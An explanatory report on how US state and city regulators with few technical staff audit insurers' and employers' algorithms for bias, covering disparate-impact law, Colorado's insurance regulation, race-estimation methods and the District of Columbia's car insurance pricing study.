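# How US state and city regulators with few technical staff have tried to audit algorithms

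## Who are these regulators, and what does it mean to audit an algorithm?

For US state and city regulators, auditing an algorithm means checking whether software that helps make decisions about people treats some groups worse than others. Since 2021, a few state and city agencies have taken on this job for decisions about whom insurers cover and at what price, and whom employers hire or promote. Insurers use statistical models to set premiums, accept or refuse applicants, and handle claims. Hiring software is more varied. *Select Issues* (2023), guidance from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes scanners that rank résumés by keyword, chatbots that reject candidates who lack set qualifications, and video tools that score facial expressions and speech patterns.

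Legislators did not create any of these agencies to inspect software. The agencies' older duties shape what information they can request, whom they can request it from, and what they do with it.

### Why the work fell to states and cities

States are the main regulators of insurance because the Supreme Court held in 1868 that insurance was not interstate commerce, which put it beyond federal regulation. The Court effectively reversed itself in 1944, but a year later Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act to preserve the states' authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) describes an industry with no federal regulator comparable to those for banks and securities. The financial reform law of 2010 mostly left this arrangement in place. It created a Federal Insurance Office with power to gather data, but when that office tried in 2023 to collect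 information on climate risk under its own authority, the resulting dispute ended with a joint effort that relied on state authority. Health insurance is a partial exception, because Medicare, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act give the federal government a much larger role. So when Colorado's legislators began to worry about insurers' algorithms, no federal agency was already responsible for overseeing them.

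Employment is different because the states and New York City were adding to existing federal oversight. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination nationwide, and the EEOC enforces it. States and many cities also have their own anti-discrimination laws and agencies to enforce them.

Federal oversight has since weakened. The EEOC decided to stop investigations based only on unequal effects, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Congress has stalled on AI legislation, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, found that the order had not discouraged state lawmakers, and that by June the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding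 money. Lawmakers had, however, retreated from broad attempts to hold AI developers responsible for bias and turned to narrower bills. Colorado and New York City both acted in 2021, well before this federal retreat, though it can explain why their work matters more now.

### Three kinds of agency

Every state has an insurance department or its equivalent. It licenses insurers and agents, reviews insurance products and premium rates where state law requires it, and periodically examines companies, according to *National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2026), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Some examinations look at whether the company can pay its claims. Others, called market conduct examinations, look at how it treats customers. This gives the department a strong starting position for checking an algorithm, because it can ask a licensed company for records without waiting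 for a customer to complain.

State-by-state regulation is awkward because a large insurer operates in many states and could face the same questions from dozens of departments. State regulators founded the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in 1871 to deal with common problems of this sort. Its members are the regulators of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories, but the NAIC is a private, tax-exempt organization and cannot make law. It drafts model laws, which bind insurers only in states whose legislatures enact them, and model regulations, which state regulators can choose to adopt. Its December 2023 model bulletin on insurers' use of AI has even less legal force, and each department may issue it as its own guidance.

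The NAIC's main way to put pressure on states is its accreditation program, which checks every state's oversight of insurers' finances and requires each state to adopt certain model laws. The NAIC has suspended seven regulators since 1990. But the program concerns solvency, so a state can keep its accreditation without ever examining an algorithm. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2025), an insurance trade group asked whether states would have to join the trial of a new tool for examining insurers' AI. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, replied that the NAIC had no authority to make them.

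State civil rights agencies, such as those of California, Illinois and New Jersey, enforce their states' anti-discrimination laws in employment, housing and other areas. They can investigate, and some can write detailed regulations, but they do not license employers or routinely inspect them the way insurance departments inspect insurers. Most of their cases begin when a person files a complaint. This works well for a worker whose manager said something revealing, but poorly for software, because a rejected applicant may not know that a program scored the application and cannot see how it scored everyone else.

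New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) differs from the other regulators. It licenses certain kinds of business and enforces workplace rules such as the city's paid sick leave law. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination claims, but the city council gave the DCWP responsibility for Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools. The DCWP therefore checks employers' paperwork on bias but doesn't decide whether they discriminated.

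### What an audit checks, and who does it

People use the word "audit" for two different activities. In a governance review, an examiner looks at a firm's policies, records and lines of responsibility. The examiner might ask whether an insurer keeps a list of its models, who approves new ones, what the outside vendor promised, and whether anyone checked, but does not measure what the models do. In outcome testing, someone sorts a model's decisions by race or sex and compares the results.

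Governance review is much easier than outcome testing for an agency with few technical staff, because it uses skills that examiners already have, such as reading files and interviewing managers. But a firm with excellent records can have a biased model, and a firm that fails the review may have a fair model that it didn't document. Outcome testing would catch the bias, but the tester needs to know each person's race or sex. Employers often record both, while insurers usually record sex but not race. Outcome testing also requires some knowledge of statistics, and it can measure a gap between groups but not explain it.

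One of the three ways a regulator can audit an algorithm is to examine the firm with its own staff, as in a market conduct examination. This gives the public the most independent check but takes the most staff time.

The agency can instead leave the firm to test itself. The EEOC encouraged employers in 2023 to run such analyses on an ongoing basis, and Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, told the NAIC's working group that companies could use its examination tool to begin a voluntary self-audit. The firm already has the data and understands the system, but it also has the least reason to look for problems, and outsiders may never learn what it found.

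The firm can also hire a third-party auditor, the approach New York City chose. The agency's staff then don't have to do the technical work, but the auditor's client is the company being audited. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists concerns from earlier research, including "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model version that gives the most flattering numbers.

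Who does an audit and what they check are separate choices. A hired auditor might only read policies, and an agency's own examiner might run outcome tests. When a rule calls for an "audit" or an "assessment", it helps to ask both who did the checking and what they checked.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

An outcome test needs a standard for how large a gap is worrying, and US regulators took theirs from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both shut out Black applicants and employees at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII covered the case anyway. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for a practice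 that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, and "disparate treatment" for intentional discrimination. The distinction matters a lot for algorithms because software has no intent for a court to find.

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

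Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag it. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. The agencies covered the same edge case in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). In their example, white applicants are hired at a rate of 60%. A rate of 48% for Hispanic applicants gives a ratio of exactly 80%, which is not flagged, while a rate of 45% for American Indian applicants gives 75%, which is.

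An impact ratio does not reflect how many people it describes. If a tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as 50 against 40 out of 100 would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. With 500 against 400 out of 1,000, the ratio is again 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. The rule can therefore err in both directions. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio of 0.6 fails the rule, though the sample is too small to be good evidence of a real difference. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio of 0.84 passes, yet 800 fewer women got through. Federal regulations allow for both problems (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

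The guidelines also apply the test to the whole selection process first, and the agencies normally expect an employer to examine each component only if that shows a gap. An audit of a hiring algorithm instead looks at a single component. Suppose managers interview the 50 men and 40 women from the example and hire 10 of each. The tool has an impact ratio of 0.8, but the whole hiring process has a ratio of 1. The opposite can easily happen too, when a tool that shows no gap is followed by a biased interview.

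A low ratio is therefore a warning sign, not a legal finding. The agencies wrote in 1979 that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition", and the EEOC was still calling it "merely a rule of thumb" in 2023. A Title VII case has three steps. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and even there a high ratio does not rule out a finding of disparate impact.

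Disparate impact is itself now in dispute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal Justice Department opinion, declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to even them out. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. On this view, unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intent, and nearly any rational business reason is a sufficient defense. The opposing argument, which goes back to *Griggs*, is that an arbitrary barrier keeps people out of work whatever the employer intended.

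The law firm Crowell & Moring advised in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda, which the National Law Review summarized, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescinding the guidelines would not change state or city law, but the constitutional argument might if courts accept it, because the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection binds the states directly.

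### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

The table includes two state laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Colorado enacts Senate Bill 21-169, on insurers |
| December 2021 | Local Law 144 becomes law in New York City |
| May 2023 | EEOC issues its guidance on hiring algorithms |
| July 2023 | DCWP begins to enforce Local Law 144 |
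| November 2023 | Colorado's first regulation under the 2021 law, for life insurers, takes effect |
| December 2023 | NAIC adopts its model bulletin |
| August 2024 | Illinois amends its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI, from January 2026 |
| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53, on frontier AI developers |
| October 2025 | California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring decisions take effect; Colorado extends its insurance regulation to auto and health insurers |
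| December 2025 | New Jersey adopts its disparate-impact rules; New York State enacts the RAISE Act, on frontier AI developers; President Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
| Early 2026 | NAIC's target for the first state trials of its AI examination tool |
| June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel issues its opinion on disparate impact |
| November 2026 | EEOC's target for rescinding the 1978 guidelines; no final rule publicly known by early December |

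## What has Colorado required of insurers, and what has it checked?

Colorado requires life, car and health insurers to set up a system for overseeing the outside data and algorithms they use, and to report on that system every year. The Colorado Division of Insurance has collected these reports since 2024. As of June 2026 it still did not require any insurer to report test results, and no findings from the reports had become known by early December.

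### The 2021 law

In *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), the Colorado General Assembly found that insurers were relying more and more on outside information about consumers, that its accuracy varied greatly, and that some models using it might have no good rationale in insurance. The law's term for this information is external consumer data and information sources, or ECDIS. It covers any source that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) or to draw conclusions about a customer's lifestyle. The law's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. The bill passed the Senate 21 to 14 and the House 41 to 23, according to the General Assembly's page on the bill, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

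The law bans unfair discrimination based on race or color, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The ban covers insurers' conduct in general and, under rules the insurance commissioner must write, their use of ECDIS and of any model that draws on it. It applies to prices, marketing, claims and health insurers' decisions about which treatments to approve. Title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance are exempt.

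Under the law, a data source or model discriminates unfairly if it correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, beyond what the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably explain. Suppose a pricing model charges Black drivers 15% more on average. If their claims also cost the insurer 15% more, the model probably passes. If their claims cost only 5% more, the remaining gap needs another explanation. This test is more demanding than the four-fifths rule because it requires data on claims as well as on who got what price. The law sets no threshold for the unexplained gap.

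Colorado law requires the insurance commissioner to hold public meetings on each type of insurance with insurers, agents, consumer representatives and other interested parties before adopting rules for it. No rule could take effect before January 2023. The rules must require insurers to disclose what outside data they use and how, run a risk management framework, assess its results, and have an officer attest that it works continuously.

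Under the law, the commissioner may also examine any insurer's use of outside data or models, and the insurer must cooperate. In return, the law treats everything insurers hand over as a trade secret, which protects it from open-records requests, subpoenas and private lawsuits. The commissioner can use the material in enforcement and can publish it in aggregated or de-identified form.

### The fight over the first draft

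The Division started with life insurance. In 2022 it surveyed the industry and put Jason Lapham, until then its director of life and health rates and forms, in charge of carrying out the law, according to Carlton Fields' *Colorado Division of Insurance Announces Life Insurance Underwriting Data Call*. It planned one rule on governance and one on testing, and released a draft of the governance rule in February 2023.

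That draft would have required insurers to document "all decisions" over a model's life, including who made each one, why, and on what evidence. The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, objected. In *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* (Morelli, 2023), the group's senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, said that the level of detail "appears unworkable" and that the information would not lend itself to useful analysis. He also expected the rule to discourage innovation, and found it hard to see how the data collection or the governance and testing procedures would benefit consumers.

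The Division had already answered the first complaint at a public meeting on February 7. It said life insurers' replies to its survey had varied so widely that it needed to set out the minimum it expected (Carlton Fields' *Colorado February 7 Stakeholder Meeting Shines Light* (2023)). Consumer advocates at the meeting liked the detail because it would make the Division's review easier. Carlton Fields, a law firm, thought the minimum might be too burdensome for all but the largest insurers.

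The Division's case that consumers would benefit rested more on what might happen than on what had happened. In Government Technology's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance* (2023), Lapham argued that very complicated models could discriminate without anyone intending it, and that similar customers should not pay different prices. Lapham acknowledged that it was unclear how much insurers were using outside data. Of ten carriers the Division had surveyed, some had little or no governance of outside data and AI tools, while others had fairly well-developed systems. The Division's other evidence was of biased tools in hiring and lending, and of car insurers whose prices varied with credit scores, education and job titles.

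Bayerle had a point that nobody had shown harm in life insurance. But harm would have been hard to show when some insurers weren't keeping track themselves, which is a fairly good argument for requiring them to.

The Division eased its proposed rule in a second draft, released in May 2023, which Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Releases New and Improved ECDIS Governance Regulation* (2023) described as risk-based and less onerous. NYU's *The Revised Colorado AI Insurance Regulations* pointed out that the draft also narrowed the core duty from all the protected groups to race alone. The Division adopted the rule with that limit in September 2023. An insurer whose model disadvantaged gay applicants, for example, could still be violating the statute, but the rule does not require it to look for the problem.

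### What Regulation 10-1-1 requires, step by step

Colorado's current rule, the Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, lists 14 duties for insurers that use external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) or models that draw on them. The rule does not cover a model that uses only traditional factors, however complex the model is.

An insurer must write down the principles that guide its use of outside data and models. Its board, or a committee of the board, must oversee the whole framework. Senior managers must set the strategy, be accountable for it, and receive regular reports on performance and risks. The insurer also needs a working group drawn from departments such as legal, underwriting, actuarial, data science and customer service.

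The insurer also needs written policies for every stage from a model's design to its monitoring, along with staff training. It must have a way to rank risks with customers in mind, and a complaints process that gives people enough information to act on a decision against them. It must keep an up-to-date inventory of every outside data source and every model that uses one, with version numbers, detailed descriptions, purposes and outputs, and it must explain any material change. The inventory is probably the most useful item for a regulator, because an examiner can't ask about a model without knowing that it exists.

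Only two duties concern what the models do. The insurer must describe its quantitative testing for unfair discrimination, including the method, assumptions, results and any fixes. It must also describe how it monitors the models' performance, including "drift", the loss of accuracy as conditions change from those reflected in a model's training data.

Many insurers buy scores and models from outside vendors, so the rule requires a documented process for choosing and overseeing those vendors. The insurer remains responsible for a vendor's model and must produce any document about it that the Division considers necessary. The vendor can send the document straight to the Division if it does not want the insurer to see how the model works. The insurer must review the whole framework every year.

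Insurers keep most of this documentation themselves unless the Division asks for it. The Division automatically receives only an annual report of at most ten pages, including an executive summary, that covers 13 of the duties. The report gives the job title and qualifications of each person responsible for a requirement, but names are optional. An officer must sign a statement that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problems. Penalties for noncompliance range from fines to loss of the insurer's license.

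An insurer that uses no ECDIS files a signed statement saying so instead. Every insurer in the three lines of business has to file one or the other, so the Division can at least notice if a company files nothing.

### What changed in 2025

In August 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance extended its *Regulation 10-1-1* to private car insurance and health benefit plans, effective October 15. The extended version keeps most of the original's structure.

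| | 2023 version | 2025 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers | Life | Life, private car, health |
| Outside data | One list of examples | A list for each line; the car list adds telematics (data from sensors on driving), and the health list excludes medical records |
| Quality of data | No specific standard | Data must be credible, relevant and appropriate for its purpose |
| Testing | Describe any testing for unfair discrimination | Describe the quantitative testing that the Division's rules require |
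| Health care approvals | Not covered | A health care provider must be ultimately responsible when a model informs a decision to deny or modify care |
| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025, for car and health insurers |
| Full documentation available on request, and first annual report due | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026, for car and health insurers |

The Division again started with a more ambitious draft and cut it back, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025), written for the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. Comments from the American Academy of Actuaries (2025), a professional body that supported the state's overall aim, help explain why drafting was hard. The draft had defined an "adverse decision" by comparison with the most favorable treatment. The actuaries argued that, under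 this definition, a life insurance applicant who missed out on the fast-track process could have suffered an adverse decision even if the slower process led to a better offer. The draft also called for insurers to check data for "statistical representativeness". The actuaries asked whether that meant representative of an insurer's own customers or of its target market, and whether insurers were now supposed to test court records for bias.

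The final text has neither phrase. The wording "credible, relevant, and appropriate" is easier for insurers to accept but gives an examiner less to measure.

Oddly, the new list for car insurers leaves out occupation. The statute names occupation as a kind of outside data, and in 2023 the Division cited job titles as an example of what worried it about car insurance. The list only gives examples, so job titles may still count.

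The change to the testing language matters most. In 2023 insurers had to fix unfair discrimination "if detected". The duty now covers discrimination detected through testing that the Division has established. The Division published a draft testing rule in September 2023 but had not adopted one by June 2026. On a literal reading, an insurer that ran its own test in the meantime and found a problem would have no duty under the regulation to report or fix it, though the statute's ban would still apply.

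### What has the Division done with the reports?

Life insurers emailed their progress reports in June 2024, in whatever format they liked. Before their first full reports were due that December, they asked the Colorado Division of Insurance how to describe tests that it had not yet specified, and the Division told them to leave that part out. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) repeated the waiver for the December 2025 reports but stated that later ones would be expected to cover testing. In June 2026, however, the Division extended the waiver to life, car and health insurers until it adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary for the industry. The first full reports from car and health insurers, due three weeks later, could therefore omit testing.

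The best public evidence of what happened to the filings comes from annual presentations to state legislators. In January 2025 the Division told them it was reviewing the first filings from life insurers (Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing* (2025)). A year later it reported that it had received second annual reports from life insurers and the first filings from car and health insurers (Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing* (2026)). It had also obtained detailed pricing and underwriting data from some car insurers to help design a test. Neither set of slides gives the number of filings, the number of insurers that could not attest to compliance, or anything the reviewers learned.

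As of early December 2026, the Division was not known to have published a review of the filings, or to have penalized or examined any insurer under the regulation. It may have questioned insurers privately, or mentioned the regulation in a routine examination report that drew no news coverage. Outsiders can't tell whether it has reviewed the filings carefully in private or left them unread.

Confidentiality explains only part of this. The same presentations cover dental insurers, which must report the share of premiums they spend on patient care. The Division received 55 of these filings in 2024 and 54 in 2025, posted the data online with links to each insurer's report, and planned to investigate companies far from the average. The 2021 law bars the Division from publishing the algorithm reports this way but allows it to publish aggregated data. It could say how many insurers use outside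 data, how many filed correction plans and which requirements they found hardest to meet, without naming a company. The law originally required the Division to report to legislators each year on its rules, its consultations and any resulting change in insurance rates, but that requirement expired in July 2025.

The other difference is that a dental insurer's report can be reduced to a number, so staff can calculate an average and see which insurers are far from it. A governance report is a narrative, which staff can't compare with an average. With about 120 positions for all its work, the Division can easily log the reports, check for a signature and see that each has something on all 13 duties, but finding out whether the contents are true is harder.

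An insurer might state in two sentences of its report that it keeps a complete inventory of its models. To verify that, an examiner would have to request the inventory, interview the marketing, pricing and claims departments, and read vendor contracts to find out which models the insurer actually uses. To check how the insurer monitors a single model, the examiner would need the model's past predictions, the actual outcomes and someone able to compare the two. The ten-page limit makes the reports quicker to read, but it leaves less than a page for each duty, so almost any serious question means going back to the insurer. An officer's signature gives companies a reason to be careful, though probably a weaker one if they doubt that anyone will follow up.

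Statements that an insurer uses no outside data are the hardest to check from the filing alone. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* (2025) lets each insurer choose the format, as long as the statement is clear and an officer signs it, and does not ask for evidence. An insurer could make a false statement in good faith if, for example, its marketing department bought a consumer score that the compliance office did not know about.

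A small staff might be able to do a useful check of insurers' attestations without any statistics. The Division already meets with the vendors that sell models to insurers. If a few vendors shared their customer lists, or examiners asked a sample of insurers for their data contracts, staff could look for companies that buy outside data after attesting that they use none.

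## How can a regulator test for racial bias when insurers do not record race?

Insurers seldom know a customer's race, so a regulator who wants to compare outcomes has to estimate it, usually from the customer's name and address. Colorado proposed in 2023 that life insurers run such a test every year, but no version of that rule was known to be in force by early December 2026. The District of Columbia's insurance department ran a test itself, on car insurance, and needed almost two and a half years. (Audits of hiring software have gaps in their race data as well, but employers can at least ask applicants.)

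### Estimating race from a name and address

Both regulators chose Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. The research institute RAND developed an earlier version, BISG, which uses only surname and address. Ioan Voicu of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, added first names in 2018.

The method relies on public tables of how common each surname, first name and neighborhood is among people of each race. For any one person, the chance of belonging to a race is proportional to a product of three numbers:

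P(race given surname) × P(first name given race) × P(neighborhood given race)

Dividing each race's product by the total for all races makes the chances add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the people who share a woman's surname belong to group A and 70% to group B. Her first name belongs to 0.2% of group A and 0.1% of group B. 0.06% of group A and 0.02% of group B live in her neighborhood.

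- Group A: 0.3 × 0.002 × 0.0006 = 0.00000036
- Group B: 0.7 × 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.00000014

The total is 0.00000050, so the chance that she belongs to group A is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. Based on her surname alone, group B was more likely, and the chance of A was 30%. Her first name, which is twice as common in group A, raised that chance to 46%, and her neighborhood raised it to 72%.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that multiplying the numbers like this assumes that surname, first name and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That is often not quite true. Among Asian Americans, for example, people with Vietnamese surnames are more likely than others to live in Vietnamese neighborhoods.

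The analyst also has to decide how to use a probability like 0.72. The analyst can label the woman as group A and ignore the uncertainty. If the test includes 100 people like her, all 100 count as group A, though about 28 of them belong to group B. Alternatively, the analyst can count each person as 0.72 of a member of A and 0.28 of a member of B.

State regulators are still learning the method. *A Summary of Research Sponsored by the Society of Actuaries* (Andrews, 2024) is a set of slides for a one-hour meeting of the NAIC's working group on AI. It starts with definitions and "What is a Probability?" and ends with BIFSG's accuracy problems. The slides are based on *Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity* (Baeder, Baird and colleagues, 2024).

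### How often the estimates are wrong, and what that does to a test

Several Southern states record voters' race, so researchers can compare BISG's estimates with voters' own answers. With the Census Bureau's surname list, BISG put 16.7% of these voters in the wrong group and failed to identify half of the Asian Americans. Adding names from the voter files cut the overall error to 13.2%, but BISG still failed to identify 41% of Asian Americans.

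*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) reports that BIFSG, which adds first names to BISG, did worse than BISG for Black people in its tests. Its coverage, the share of people it could classify at all, was 43.4% lower. Its F1 score, which combines how many Black people the method finds with how often its "Black" label is right, was 3.8% lower. First names should help, because Black and white Americans share many surnames but tend to have distinct first names. The main cause of the worse results was the standard list of first names, which comes from mortgage applications and leaves out many names. An improved version of BIFSG recovered most of the lost coverage.

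*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) finds that errors in inferring race from census data are strongly correlated with race, because the census undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames.

If the mistakes in labeling race were random, they would make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,000 on average and white drivers $700, a gap of $300. If 20% of the people labeled Black are really white, and 10% of the people labeled white are really Black, the labeled groups average $940 and $730, and the gap shrinks to $210.

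Mistakes that aren't random can instead make the measured gap too large. Suppose 80% of Black drivers live in mostly Black neighborhoods and pay $1,100, while the other 20% live in mostly white neighborhoods and pay $700, the same as white drivers. The true gap is $320. If the method mislabels everyone in that 20% as white, the measured gap is $400. A regulator can't tell from the estimates alone which kind of error it has. It would need a sample of customers who had stated their race, and neither Colorado's draft nor the District's study called for one.

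### Colorado's draft test

In late September 2023, about a week after adopting its governance rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft testing rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* (ECDIS). It applied to life insurers that use ECDIS in underwriting. Insurers would estimate the race of everyone who had applied since they began using ECDIS, sort the applicants into four groups (Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white), and compare the groups' outcomes with a regression. A regression estimates how much an outcome varies with one factor while holding others, called controls, constant.

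| | Approvals | Premiums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of coverage |
| Type of regression | Logistic (for yes-or-no outcomes) | Linear |
| Controls allowed | Policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender, tobacco use | The same five |
| Statistical trigger | Difference from white applicants with a p-value below 0.05 | The same, for white policyholders |
| Size trigger | Gap of at least 5 percentage points | At least 5% above the average for all policies |

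An insurer could stop as soon as a group missed either trigger. A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20.

The size trigger for approvals is stricter than the four-fifths rule when most applicants succeed. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the six-point gap is enough to require more testing. The premium trigger is looser because it compares a group with the average instead of with white customers. If white and Hispanic customers each held half the policies and paid $1.00 and $1.06 per $1,000 of coverage, Hispanic customers would pay 6% more than white customers but only 2.9% more than the average of $1.03, and testing would stop.

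Small insurers would seldom reach the size trigger. Suppose an insurer approves 360 of 400 white applicants and 33 of 40 Black applicants. The gap is 7.5 points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, so the insurer could stop testing. An insurer with the same approval rates and ten times as many applicants would have to continue.

An insurer that hit both triggers would look for the variables responsible. It would run one regression with all its variables, traditional and external, and a second with estimated race added. If a credit score predicts denials partly because it stands in for race, its weight (the coefficient) should change once race is in the regression. Under the draft, if any external variable's coefficient differed between the two regressions, that variable and the model using it would be "unfairly discriminatory". The insurer would have to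 take reasonable steps to fix the problem immediately, test that the fix worked, and report the details to the Division.

The draft sets no minimum size for that difference, which is a serious flaw. Adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients at least slightly, so the rule, read literally, would fail almost every external variable that reached this stage, whether or not it was related to the gap.

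The draft also doesn't use claims data, though the 2021 law allows a gap that losses and costs can reasonably explain. The omission is understandable for life insurance, because most claims come decades after the insurer sets the price. An applicant's health history could have been a rough substitute, but it is not among the five controls.

Every April from 2024, each insurer would have reported to the Division its approval gaps, average premiums by race, model versions and the share of applications it had left out. The Division still lacks this data. Staff could have used it to compare companies, as they do with dental insurers, but each company would still have done its own testing.

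### The comments, and the rule that has not arrived

The Division held a hearing on October 19 and took written comments for another week, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) objected to much of the method. It pointed out that BIFSG can give different answers depending on the census year and on whether the analyst uses single labels or probabilities, and that coefficients shift whenever a variable is added. It asked why health history was missing from the controls. It also thought "policy type" was too crude because permanent insurance includes products with different guarantees and therefore different prices, so someone who chose a more expensive product could appear to have been discriminated against.

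Alvarez and colleagues note that the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of the rule in June 2024. It let insurers choose among methods for estimating race, with a list of frequently asked questions from the Division as guidance, and began with a screening test. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) liked the flexibility but doubted that insurers should start with a regression, because life insurance is voluntary and Colorado might not produce enough applications for a statistically significant result once they were divided by product and type of underwriting.

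At a second meeting in September 2024, participants argued that premiums were a poor outcome to test. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed, because life insurance premiums depend on many things besides the models. Letting insurers choose how to estimate race allows each one to pick the method that shows the smallest gap, and it prevents the Division from comparing companies.

No version had taken effect by June 2026, according to ResourcePro. Meanwhile, the Division was collecting data to test car insurance, where people file claims often enough to compare them with prices.

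### The District of Columbia's study

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking collected data and had it analyzed without first writing a testing rule. An earlier examination had found that insurers' car insurance models worked as intended and contained no factor that would directly introduce bias, but it could not determine whether the models' results were biased. The department's new study, *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, therefore compared prices instead of examining how the models worked.

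The department hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA ran the analysis and met weekly with the department's staff. The firm had also helped Colorado carry out its 2021 law, so two of the regulators furthest along in this work relied on the same consultant.

All 23 insurers that sold personal car insurance in the District had to submit data for 2019 to 2021. The main analysis covered policies with one car and one driver, which made up 64% of the total. ORCAA matched 94% of addresses to a census block and assigned each customer the single most likely race. When a name or address was missing, it used the remaining information. Neither ORCAA nor the department audited the insurers' data.

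Black drivers paid $1,031 a year on average and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. Hispanic drivers paid $849, and Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722. ORCAA then used a linear regression to control for factors including age, driving record, marital status, coverage limits, the car's age and any earlier lapse in coverage. The gap between Black and white drivers fell only to $271.

Losses told a different story. For 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, ORCAA could link premiums to claims:

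| Estimated race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses per dollar of premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much in premiums as white drivers, and their claims cost insurers 2.38 times as much. If insurers had charged both groups the same amount per dollar of losses, Black drivers would have paid about $1,690. So in the same data, Black drivers paid more than similar white drivers but less than would be expected from their claims.

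The study pooled all the insurers, so it can't show which of them, if any, had a problem. Some of the gap could come from Black drivers buying from more expensive companies. Quotes from agents were lower than quotes through other channels, and Black consumers were less likely to get a quote from an agent. No insurer reported checking whether its rating factors were correlated with race, which may be the finding a regulator can most easily act on.

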